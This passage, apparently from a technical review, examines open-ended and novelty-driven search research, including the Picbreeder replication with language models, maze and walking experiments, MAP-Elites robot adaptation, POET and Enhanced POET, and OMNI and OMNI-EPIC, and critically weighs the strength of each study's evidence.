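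- *Semantic coverage* applies the same procedure to descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each image, and the program measures the distances between captions.
- *Semantic recall* measures how many familiar things the archive contains. For each of 1,824 nouns, the program finds the image that matches it best, then combines the results into one score.

A coverage score of 0.68 means the archive contains 101 images that are all at least 0.68 apart from one another, so a hundred near-copies of the same fox would add almost nothing to the score.

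| Who selected the images | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| Models, default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Models with 1,000 personas | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |

With default settings, the models produced more recognisable images than random choice but hardly any more variety. Giving the models personas closed about three-quarters of the gap to people in visual coverage. In semantic coverage, the models with personas scored 0.004 higher than people, a difference well within the standard error of 0.013.

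Archive size affects this comparison because a larger archive is more likely to contain images that are far apart. Earle and colleagues do not state how many images the scores for people cover. They probably compared archives of the same size, since they knew the order of publication and so could cut the human archive at any size, and they show samples from it after 2,000 sessions. If the scores cover all 9,758 images, people had an advantage. Earle and colleagues estimate that a run of about 10,000 images with full memory within each session would cost about $10,000. There is only one human archive, so nobody knows how much the scores would differ for another group of people.

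### Why similar scores did not mean similar archives

Earle and colleagues still consider the human archive clearly better. With default settings, the models published dozens of slight variations on a few shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. Language models likewise tend to give similar answers when people ask for something original. The models also seemed to take smaller steps. In one of their lineages, an abstract bird led to a car seat, then a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and finally a car, whereas people had gone from a frog to a car.

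The personas reduced the repetition, but between 10% and 20% of the images in these archives were busy, mostly grey patterns that depicted nothing. An archive of 2,000 images would contain 200 to 400 of these patterns, and they could strongly affect its coverage score, which depends on about a hundred images that are far apart. The patterns scored especially well on semantic coverage, perhaps because a model can read almost anything into a meaningless pattern and so gives each one a different caption. This is another case of the noisy-TV problem, with the caption-writing model as the observer. Some personas also had tastes that favoured noise, including one that liked bad television reception.

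Earle and colleagues preferred the human archive when judging by eye, and they recommend studies in which other people act as judges. They may also have limited the search by prompting the models to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". This goal is broad, but the original site set no goal at all.

Other changes to the set-up had mixed effects. When random choices replaced a quarter of the model's selections, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717, with no loss of recall. Models that could not see their previous turn published many duplicates, while those that could see the last ten turns became fixated, and several of their runs filled up with nearly photographic soda cans seen from above. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms.

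Even when all the selections within a session were random, the models tended to branch from the same few images. On Picbreeder, people with different tastes had spread out over the archive without being told to. Using a large number of personas had a similar effect. With only ten, each persona could keep finding its own earlier work among the 100 images on display and continue from there. One persona looking for the colour of terracotta published a long series of almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personas this was less likely, and a model often had to start from an image that didn't suit its character. Earle and colleagues think this mismatch might help reproduce the larger leaps that people made.

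They also looked inside a network that had produced a skull in one of the model-run searches. Changing its weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls, but they found no weight that simply opened the mouth or closed an eye. The network was more orderly than the gradient-descent copy and less orderly than the Picbreeder original. This suggests that some of the order can arise without human taste, but we can't tell from a single skull whether it came from NEAT or from the lack of a fixed target image. The crescents that Woolley and Stanley evolved would be a better comparison, since they used NEAT with a target, but they compared only the sizes of those networks with the originals and did not test the effect of changing individual weights.

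## Experiments with search that rewards novelty and diversity

On Picbreeder, people chose which images to keep. Novelty search replaces these choices with a measurement of how much each new result differs from earlier ones. A computer can therefore run it many times under controlled conditions, alongside a goal-directed search that uses the same amount of computation.

### Scores that lead into dead ends

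A search that pursues a goal needs a score for partial success. For a robot in a maze, the obvious score is how close it ends up to the exit in a straight line. If a blind alley stops just short of the exit, on the wrong side of a wall, a robot that gets stuck there scores very well. A robot that starts along the only real route may first have to move away from the exit, so it scores badly and the search discards it. Researchers call a score like this *deceptive*. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when people try to pull their fingers out, so they must first push them inward.

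Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the objective in a reasonable time. This definition is practical, but people can only identify a deceptive problem by failing to solve it. By definition, pursuing the objective works badly on deceptive problems, but this leaves open how many real problems are deceptive. Lehman and Stanley expect deception to become more likely as goals become more ambitious.

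A better score can sometimes remove the deception. If the maze score measured distance along the corridors instead of through the walls, robots in the blind alley would no longer look successful. But calculating that score requires knowing the route.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search needs a *behaviour descriptor*, the few measured features by which it decides how different two artefacts are. In the maze experiments, the descriptor is the position where the robot ends up. The search repeats four steps:

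1. Run each robot in the population and record its endpoint.
2. Give each robot a novelty score, based on how far its endpoint is from others in the population and the archive.
3. Add a robot's endpoint to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Let the robots with the highest scores reproduce, with small random changes.

The novelty score of an endpoint x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

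where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest endpoints and "dist" is the distance between two endpoints. Suppose earlier robots stopped at (0,0), (1,0) and (4,4), and k is 2. A new robot stops at (0.5,0). Its two nearest neighbours are both 0.5 away, so it scores 0.5. Another stops at (3,0), which is 2 from (1,0) and 3 from (0,0), so it scores 2.5 and is more likely to reproduce. If its endpoint enters the archive, the next robot to stop at (3,0) has neighbours at distances 0 and 2 and scores only 1. The reward for reaching a place thus falls once a robot has been there, which pushes the search onwards.

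Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in their experiments, which favour outlying robots more strongly. The scores of 0.5 and 2.5 would become 0.25 and 6.5. The position of the exit does not affect the score, but the program checks whether any robot has reached it so that it can stop the search.

### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder, to evolve neural networks that steered a simulated robot. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the exit. They compared choosing which networks reproduced by closeness to the exit, by novelty and at random. Everything else stayed the same, and each run tested up to 250,000 robots in the two enclosed mazes. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

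| Maze | Closeness to the exit | Novelty | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

Novelty search and goal-directed search both solved the medium maze every time, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 robots and goal-directed search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing at random.

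In their second, much harder task, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and its network could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Goal-directed search rewarded distance from the start. Novelty search recorded the robot's position once a second and rewarded unusual sequences of positions, so a new way of falling over could score as well as a good walk. Over 50 runs of each method, the best walker in each run averaged 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with goal-directed search. The best walker from any run covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with goal-directed search. More than 40% of the goal-directed runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, probably because lunging forwards gains distance sooner than learning to step.

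The networks from novelty search were also about a third the size of the others in both the medium maze and the walking task. The larger networks resemble the needlessly complicated ones that Woolley and Stanley got when they evolved images towards a target.

Other researchers have confirmed the maze result. Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced it in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) ran 100 trials per method in several mazes and added a third method, surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from what recent trends in the population predict. In a very hard maze, goal-directed search never succeeded, novelty search succeeded in 85 trials and surprise search in 99. In the hardest maze, the figures were 0, 48 and 67. Evidently, rewarding difference from past behaviour is not the only way to avoid dead ends.

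These are good experiments on problem-solving, but they do not test whether a search can keep inventing, because each run ended when a robot reached the exit or the budget ran out. They also provide no evidence about how the robots would handle unforeseen situations, because each robot was tested only in the maze where it had evolved.

### When the behaviour space is too large

The last row of the table shows a limit of novelty search. With two outer walls gone, a robot could leave the maze and wander across an endless plain. Every new spot on the plain counted as novel, but reaching it taught the robot nothing about corridors. Lehman and Stanley conclude that novelty search sometimes needs a domain that restricts what can happen. They note that goal-directed search did no better here, so when one method fails, that is no reason to expect the other to succeed.

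Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in 2019 that novelty search eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is much better than sampling networks at random, because most random networks do the same few things, such as driving into the nearest wall. But uniform coverage is only useful if the interesting behaviours take up a reasonable share of the space. If 1% of all endpoints in a maze were near the exit, a uniform sample would hit one about once in 100 attempts. If removing a wall made the space 1,000 times larger, it would take about 100,000 attempts.

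The theory describes the long run, and a real search may find what it needs much sooner. Lehman and Stanley tried a descriptor that recorded the robot's position 200 times during a run, giving 400 numbers instead of two. This made the space of possible paths vastly larger, but the search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They think this is because NEAT's growing networks produce simple behaviours first and chaotic ones later. The size of a descriptor is therefore a poor guide to whether novelty search will work.

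Which differences a descriptor ignores can matter more than how coarse it is. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a grid of only 16 squares and treated all endpoints in a square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still reliably succeeded. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Under that description, a robot in a blind alley looks the same as one at an equal distance on the real route, so once the first is in the archive, the second earns little reward for novelty. The grid merges only robots that end close together, which usually have similar chances of reaching the exit.

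### When pursuing a goal works better

Novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find a rough solution, then improving that solution by searching for an objective. In Mouret's experiments, rewarding novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but also rewarding closeness to the exit gave more exact solutions. Lehman and Stanley also warn against concluding that novelty search is better than searching for an objective.

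Novelty search can be much worse than goal-directed search on easier problems. *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student project, compared the two on another walking task, and goal-directed NEAT won by a substantial margin in every experiment. One student project is weak evidence, but it does show that novelty search's advantage in the 2011 walking task does not extend to every walking task.

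*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) poses a more serious challenge because it uses the deceptive maze itself. It splits the objective into parts according to where the robot earns its reward. With four parts, for example, the robot gets a separate score for its progress in each quarter of the maze, and the four scores add up to the original total. A method called *lexicase selection* then chooses each parent by going through the parts in a random order and keeping only the robots that do best on each. This allows a robot that does unusually well in one remote corner to reproduce even if its total is poor. With 16 or 64 parts, this method outperformed MAP-Elites, a popular method designed to collect diverse solutions.

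So diversity can help without anyone rewarding it directly. But an experimenter still had to decide to split the reward by location, which is also the descriptor that makes novelty search work in mazes. Both methods rely on someone knowing that the robot's location matters.

### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality diversity methods search for solutions that are both good and different from one another, which is what most engineers want. MAP-Elites, the method in that comparison, is one of the simplest. Mouret and Jeff Clune describe it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), where they call their experimental data preliminary.

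Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to collect gaits for a six-legged robot. Their descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Six legs with five possible values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait, and the archive has one cell for each. The program worked as follows:

1. It generated 400 random gaits, simulated each for five seconds, and recorded its speed and type.
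2. It put each gait in the cell for its type. If two gaits belonged in the same cell, it kept the faster one.
3. It picked a stored gait at random, copied it with small random changes and simulated the copy.
4. It stored the copy if the copy's cell was empty or held a slower gait, then returned to step 3.

A gait with a speed of 0.02 metres per second is kept if it is the first in its cell, while one with a speed of 0.20 is discarded if its cell already contains a gait with a speed of 0.25. A changed copy of a gait often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a slow, odd gait can lead to a fast gait of another type.

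After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the archive contained about 13,000 gaits. Cully and colleagues also compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, giving each 20 million simulations. MAP-Elites filled 83% of the cells and random sampling filled 55%. The stored gaits averaged 0.22 metres per second with MAP-Elites and 0.06 with random sampling. The comparison would be more informative if it had included an ordinary optimiser, which might have found one very fast gait with far less computation.

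### A robot that loses a leg

Cully and colleagues built the archive by simulating an intact robot on flat ground, then damaged the real robot. It had no sensors to diagnose the damage and no plan for any particular type, but it could estimate its speed with a camera.

The robot starts with the gait that was fastest in simulation. If this turns out slower than predicted, the program lowers its predictions for similar gaits as well. After one test, the new prediction for any other gait is roughly

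new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

where similarity runs from 1 for the same type of gait to almost 0 for a very different one. Suppose gait A managed 0.40 metres per second in simulation but manages only 0.05 on the damaged robot, a shortfall of 0.35. Gait B has a similarity of 0.6 to A and a simulated speed of 0.38, so its prediction falls to 0.38 − 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.17. Gait C is very different from A and keeps its prediction of 0.30, so the robot tries C next. The full method also adds a small bonus for gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The robot stops once it has measured a speed of at least 90% of the best prediction left in the archive.

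The table compares the median speeds after this process with those of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition of the robot | Hand-designed gait | After searching the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

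With a damaged or missing leg, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds. It reached the 20-trial limit without meeting its stopping rule in only 2 of 240 experiments.

Most of the benefit came from the archive. Cully and colleagues simulated the loss of each leg in turn and allowed 17 trials for recovery. The full method reached 0.26 metres per second, and trying gaits from the archive at random reached 0.21. Two standard learning methods without the archive reached 0.04 and 0.02, and neither exceeded 0.08 even with 150 trials.

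This is a small example of diversify-and-filter. The program collected thousands of ways to walk before the robot was damaged. When a leg broke, most of the fast gaits stopped working, and the robot found one of the few that still worked, often one that hardly used the broken leg. A single robot did the filtering by trying gaits itself, so a failed gait caused a few seconds of stumbling instead of the loss of a machine. This avoids the worst drawback of the delivery fleet, which lost nearly all its members.

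Cully and colleagues' result is the strongest on robustness in this line of research, but it only partly supports the hope that open-ended search helps agents generalise beyond their training. The search was not open-ended, because it filled an archive with a fixed number of cells and used a single measure of quality. Any robot engineer could also have anticipated a broken leg, even though the simulator didn't include one. The main comparison was with a fixed gait. A comparison with a network trained conventionally on robots with randomly missing legs would have been a harder test. It would have shown whether generating diverse behaviours and then selecting among them works better than training for anticipated damage, when both are possible.

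The robot also had to be able to fail safely several times and measure how well it was doing. A forager can't use eight trials to learn whether an unfamiliar mushroom is edible, because the first could be fatal.

Cully and colleagues also tested the robot in simulation on slopes of up to 20 degrees, using the archive built on flat ground. An intact robot always found a gait that was faster than the hand-designed one. A robot with a missing leg did well on slopes of up to about 10 degrees, but on steeper ones it slowed down and needed more trials. They attribute the poorer results on steep slopes mainly to the simple controller, which couldn't keep the legs vertical on a slope.

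They also tried the method on a robotic arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin, using an archive of about 11,000 positions. They broke the joints in 14 ways. The arm always succeeded in 12 of these conditions, but only 60% and 80% of the time in the other two, where the solutions lay outside the archive. The filter can only choose among what the search has already stored, which is a reason to want a search that keeps producing new kinds of behaviour.

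### Diverse policies from reinforcement learning

Saurabh Kumar, Aviral Kumar and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning in *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020). They trained simulated walking robots in a single environment, with one network learning several policies. The network receives a label with its usual inputs and can behave differently for each label. It earns the normal reward for the task, plus a bonus if an observer could tell from the robot's movements which label it had. It gets the bonus only when its performance on the task is close to the best achievable, so it can't earn the bonus just by falling over in different ways.

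The researchers then added obstacles, pushed the robot or disabled some of its motors. The robot tried each of its policies for a few episodes and kept the one that worked best. It generally coped better this way than with a single policy from standard reinforcement learning. For example, a policy that jumps may get past an obstacle that stops one that shuffles.

The robots had not trained on these changes, which makes this a fairer test of robustness than mazes that robots already know. But a motor failure is a familiar kind of problem, and the robots tried several policies, which is not zero-shot transfer. The number of policies was also fixed and training ended, so the result supports keeping several different solutions more than it supports open-ended search.

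### Reducing the need to choose descriptors

In all these methods, people decide which differences count. Cully and colleagues attribute the arm's two difficult cases to their choice of descriptor, the gripper's final position, which left out other important ways the arm's movements could vary. The choice mattered surprisingly little for the walking robot. When they drew six features at random from a list of 63 and simulated the loss of a leg, the results were broadly similar. But people who understood walking had written the list, which covered features such as body tilt, energy use and the force on each leg.

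Measuring everything would not solve the problem for MAP-Elites, because the archive would have too many cells to fill. With 12 features instead of six, and five values for each, it would have had about 244 million cells. Even if each of the 40 million simulations had filled a new cell, about five-sixths of the archive would have remained empty.

*Dominated Novelty Search*, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the cells altogether. As Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, it scores each solution by its average distance from the k nearest solutions that perform better. The best solution has no superiors and gets an infinite score, so it always survives. Suppose three gaits differ in how much of the time they use one particular leg, k is 1, and there is room for two of them:

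| Gait | Speed | Share of time the leg is on the ground | Distance to the nearest faster gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | infinite |
| B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The search keeps gaits A and C. It drops B, which is much faster than C, because B is almost the same as A and slightly worse. C never uses one of the legs, so it could be the most valuable of the three if that leg broke. Nobody has to set the number of cells or their boundaries in advance, but someone still has to choose the features. Dai and colleagues use the method to select language models, describing each by the tasks it can solve.

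Other methods try to automate the choice of features. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) mentions two, AURORA and dimensionless MAP-Elites. AURORA trains a neural network to compress recordings of what each robot does into a few numbers, and uses those numbers as the descriptor. An engineer doesn't have to guess which features matter, but the network tends to preserve whatever varies most in the recordings, which may be irrelevant to the task. If a camera records a robot walking past a flickering screen, the descriptor could reflect the screen more than the walk.

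## Experiments with systems that invent their own problems

Even with better descriptors, these searches would eventually run out of new things to find, because each takes place in a world that stays the same. A maze has only so many places a robot can end up, and the six-legged robot's archive has only 15,625 cells. Even competition between agents leaves most of the world unchanged. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out that two programs competing at Go will never learn to write poetry, however long they compete. They conclude that the problems have to change along with the solutions.

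*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) supports this with a simulation in which technologies and the problems they address adapt to each other. Growth was open-ended only when the space of problems kept expanding. But in the simulation that space is also an upper limit on resources, so the result follows partly from the model's design.

### Mazes and solvers that evolve together

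Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that had to navigate them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. This requirement is a *minimal criterion*, so doing better than the others brings no extra reward. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, trace the idea back to a modification of novelty search.

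Without an archive or a behaviour descriptor, a single run produced a wide range of mazes and networks that could solve them. According to *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), Stanley also limited how many networks could reproduce by solving any one maze. Otherwise the whole population could presumably have reproduced by solving a few easy mazes.

Wang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this method. Once a network had solved a maze, there was no pressure on it to get better at that maze. And a new maze survived only if an existing network could solve it, so mazes became harder only by random drift. The program would delete a maze that was slightly too hard for every network, even if a little training would have enabled one of them to solve it.

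### How POET works

POET also trains agents to solve the problems it invents. In the experiments, a simulated two-legged walker crosses an obstacle course from left to right. It gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points. A short list of numbers specifies the heights of each course's stumps, the widths of its gaps, the size and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground.

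The program starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats these steps:

1. It copies courses whose walkers score at least 200, and randomly changes some of the numbers.
2. It discards a new course if the walker that comes with it scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. It ranks the remaining courses by how much they differ from the most similar courses so far, and adds the most novel ones. There is room for 20 active courses, and the oldest make way for new ones.
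4. It trains each walker on its own course.
5. From time to time, it tries every walker on all the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, either at once or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The second step adapts the minimal criterion from 2017. A score of 50 is far from a solution, so the program can keep a course that no walker can finish yet. The upper limit is new, and removes courses from which walkers can learn nothing more.

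The training method is *evolution strategies*, which tests 512 slightly altered copies of a walker's network and shifts the network's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. Wang and colleagues say any reinforcement learning method could replace it.

### What the walkers learned

To test whether walkers could solve POET's courses without POET, Wang and colleagues took five courses that it had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. They used the same training method, with five attempts per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers typically learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle. One stuck a foot into a gap and balanced there until time ran out. Freezing avoids the 100-point penalty for a fall, so the score was deceptive in the same way as scoring closeness to a maze's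 exit.

A second comparison used a curriculum in which a walker began on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, the program raised some of the obstacle settings by one step towards those of the target course. Wang and colleagues graded the targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps up to at least 2.4 units high, gaps up to at least 6 units wide, and a roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values for a standard test course for this walker are 2, 3 and 1. Walkers trained with the curriculum often solved targets that met one condition, but failed on those that met two or three.

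Three further runs of POET left out the fifth step, in which walkers move between courses. None of them solved a course that met all three conditions, whereas every run of the full version did.

One example shows why moving walkers between courses helps. On flat ground, a walker had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. The program then created a similar course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. This upright walker later replaced the shuffler on the flat course. After 3,000 more rounds of training, it scored 349 there, while the shuffler scored 309 with the same amount of training.

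These comparisons are better controlled than the attempt to evolve Picbreeder's skull. The curriculum received as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target. But that amount excludes the rest of the POET run, which trained up to 20 walkers at once and took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. The curriculum was also simple, since it only made the obstacles bigger, and an experienced engineer might have designed a better one.

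A more important limitation is that all the targets were courses POET had already solved. The results therefore show that other methods have trouble with POET's problems, but not how POET would do on a course designed by somebody else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target.

### A novelty measure without hand-picked features

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) counts the maze experiment and POET among attempts to find principles of open-ended search that apply in any domain. The original POET fell short because it measured novelty with the hand-picked numbers that described its courses. Using it for anything other than stumps and gaps would have required a new measure of novelty.

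*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this measure with one based only on how walkers perform. The program tests all current and past walkers on a course, ranks them, and converts the ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Two courses count as different if the walkers rank in a different order on each. The table gives invented scores for three walkers, with the converted ranks in brackets.

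| Walker | Flat ground | Gentle slope | High stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles | 280 (0.5) | 220 (0.5) | 60 (−0.5) |
| Strides | 250 (0) | 190 (0) | 120 (0) |
| Lifts one leg high | 200 (−0.5) | 150 (−0.5) | 240 (0.5) |

The slope lowers every score but leaves the order the same, so its distance from flat ground is 0. The stumps reverse the order, so their distance is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. The program would therefore choose the stumps as a new challenge. Before ranking the scores, it clips very high and very low ones so that differences between walkers that all fail completely don't affect the result.

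This measure does not require information about stumps or slopes. On the original type of course, it led to courses as varied and difficult as those from the hand-picked measure, but needed about 82% more computation. It depends on the existing walkers, so if none of them lifts its legs, it may fail to distinguish a course that rewards leg-lifting from any other.

The other main change in Enhanced POET was to generate the terrain with CPPNs, the networks behind Picbreeder's images. Each network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. As on Picbreeder, NEAT lets the results become more intricate over time.

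Wang and colleagues also made it harder for a visiting walker to take over a course. About half of all attempts succeeded in the original version, but many of those visitors had just been lucky in one test. The stricter rule cut the success rate to 22% and reduced computation by a fifth without making the courses less varied or difficult.

They then repeated the comparison with direct training, using two training methods and 15 courses from five runs. Both methods solved courses from early in a run, but neither solved any of the late ones. A curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to its full height in 50 small steps also did much worse than POET on late courses.

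Dai and colleagues apply the minimal criterion to language models, which they evolve together with the tasks that test them. They remove tasks that no model in the population can solve, much as Brant and Stanley removed unsolved mazes. They also remove models that produce gibberish, which might otherwise match a correct answer by accident.

### Counting new problems

To measure whether a run was still inventing, Wang and colleagues introduced a count called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it meets two requirements:

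- It was neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker the run had produced up to then.
- A walker in the run later solved it.

Wang and colleagues plotted the count over 60,000 rounds for five runs of each version. The two curves rose at a similar rate at first, but the original POET's levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, which they attribute to its limited range of obstacles. Enhanced POET's curve kept rising almost in a straight line, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 rounds. They attribute the slowdown to the difficulty of the later courses, because agents need more training on them before those courses can produce new ones. The two versions differ in their terrain, novelty measure and rule for transferring agents between courses, so we can't tell from the curves alone how much each change contributed.

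The count is better than watching a run and deciding whether it looks inventive. If it keeps rising, the program is still producing challenges that its earlier walkers had not mastered but later ones can overcome. Random junk would not raise the count, because it would be too easy or would stay unsolved.

But the count does not distinguish new types of obstacle from harder versions of old ones. Suppose a program kept making the same hill a little steeper. The count would keep rising as long as the existing walkers struggled with each new hill and a walker later climbed it. It could even rise faster than in a run that invented a few new types of obstacle, since these would probably take longer to master.

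In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) builds on work by Banzhaf and colleagues to separate exploratory open-endedness from two more interesting kinds, expansive and transformational, according to how each relates to the space of possible behaviours. POET is exploratory because every course is a line of ground heights and the walker's body never changes, so no course could require swimming, using a tool or negotiating with another walker. Wang and colleagues expect that even Enhanced POET's curve would eventually flatten, because the algorithm would run out of new terrain that this body could cross. They attribute this limit to the obstacle courses and think the algorithm could continue in a richer world.

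The experiments offer less support for the claim about robustness. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80, and none could solve most of them. Walkers often did badly even on courses older than their own. POET had produced a collection of specialists, which could be useful for diversify-and-filter, but no walker that could handle whatever course came next. The 80 courses also came from the same run, so they were closer to the walkers' training than the held-out environments used in later experiments.

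### A language model as the judge of what is interesting

When the space of problems is large, a system needs to do more than avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard. A kitchen robot could go on indefinitely learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different patterns, each new and learnable. Researchers have tried many formulas for novelty or curiosity, but programs have usually scored well on them without doing anything worthwhile.

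In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a language model instead. The idea is that the model has learned what people find interesting from their writing, so it can act as the observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition.

OMNI combines a language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting with *learning progress*, the recent change in how often an agent succeeds at a task. The agent practises a task more often if its success rate on that task is changing. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the language model sorts the others into interesting and boring. OMNI then multiplies the chance of choosing a boring task by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practises it.

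Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing tasks in three simulated worlds. The table shows the median number of tasks that agents learned across ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in the first two worlds, or more than 60% of the time in the third.

| World | Tasks available | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
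| Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools | 15 interesting ones | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, a set of small rooms with doors and objects | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen | Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues hid the 15 interesting tasks among 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. Selecting tasks by learning progress alone kept the agent away from the impossible tasks, but it still wasted time on the repeats. OMNI avoided both. It also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same tasks in different words.

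This shows that a language model can recognise repetition, which is useful, but the experimenters had decided in advance what was boring. OMNI did almost exactly as well as an "oracle" that applied their classification directly. In a world this small, a few hand-written rules could have replaced the language model.

The kitchen is a more realistic test because GPT-4 invented the tasks there. It might suggest slicing a potato after the agent had learned to find one. The two other methods used random tasks, most of which were too difficult. GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come largely from suggesting easier tasks, and the comparison can't show how much choosing interesting tasks contributed. Each method was also scored only on tasks it had chosen, so the 13 tasks and the 2 tasks come from different tests.

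### Environments written as code

OMNI still needed people to build its environments. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), language models write the environments too. One model takes a few similar tasks from the archive, including some that the agents failed to learn, and describes a new one in words. Another writes a program that creates the scene, the reward and a test for success. A language model then compares the result with similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it, starting with the skills from the most similar task that another robot has learned. If training fails, the system can revise the task, for example by making the scene simpler.

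In one run, robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then created a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms had no boxes.

A program can describe far more environments than a list of stump heights can. Faldor and colleagues hope to reach what Clune calls *Darwin completeness*, the ability to create any possible learning environment. Their programs all run in one physics simulator, so they have not reached it, but they suggest that future versions could modify the simulator or write new ones.

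In a 200-round run meant to show the system's range, no robots were trained and every task was assumed to be solvable. The system began with three tasks in which nothing moved, and went on to invent tasks with moving platforms, buttons, levers and deliveries. Some of these differ in kind from any task the original POET could have produced, whatever its settings. But a robot might have been unable to learn many of them.

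Faldor and colleagues also tested one version of the system without an archive and another without instructions to look for interesting tasks. Both produced a significantly narrower range of tasks than the full system. They measured this range by converting each task to a point and counting how many squares of a grid the points occupied. Each version was run only three times, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

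A second comparison used real training, with five runs of each version, and a stricter form of the ANNECS count, which also requires a language model to find the task interesting compared with those already solved. The full system's count rose throughout and ended significantly higher than those of the other versions. But the full system uses a language model to choose interesting tasks, so it has an obvious advantage when a language model also judges which tasks are interesting. A panel of people who didn't know which version had produced each task would be a better judge.

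The runs with training were also short. The one that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail had 16 successes, 6 failures and 1 rejected task. A curve over so few tasks is little evidence of whether invention would continue for thousands, though they call its steady rise a new high for the field. The successes are uncertain too, because 50 people who checked whether robots had completed their tasks agreed with the automatic test only 72.7% of the time.

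As in POET, each robot was a specialist. Faldor and colleagues state that they offer no evidence of generalisation between tasks, so this work bears on the claim about invention but not the one about robustness.

### Whether human judgment solves the problem or limits the search

Using a language model's judgment is a practical way to identify what is meaningful, a problem that formulas have not solved. If open-ended search is supposed to produce meaningful things, it is reasonable to start with people's sense of meaning, which the model draws on. This approach also works in many domains without a new behaviour descriptor for each.

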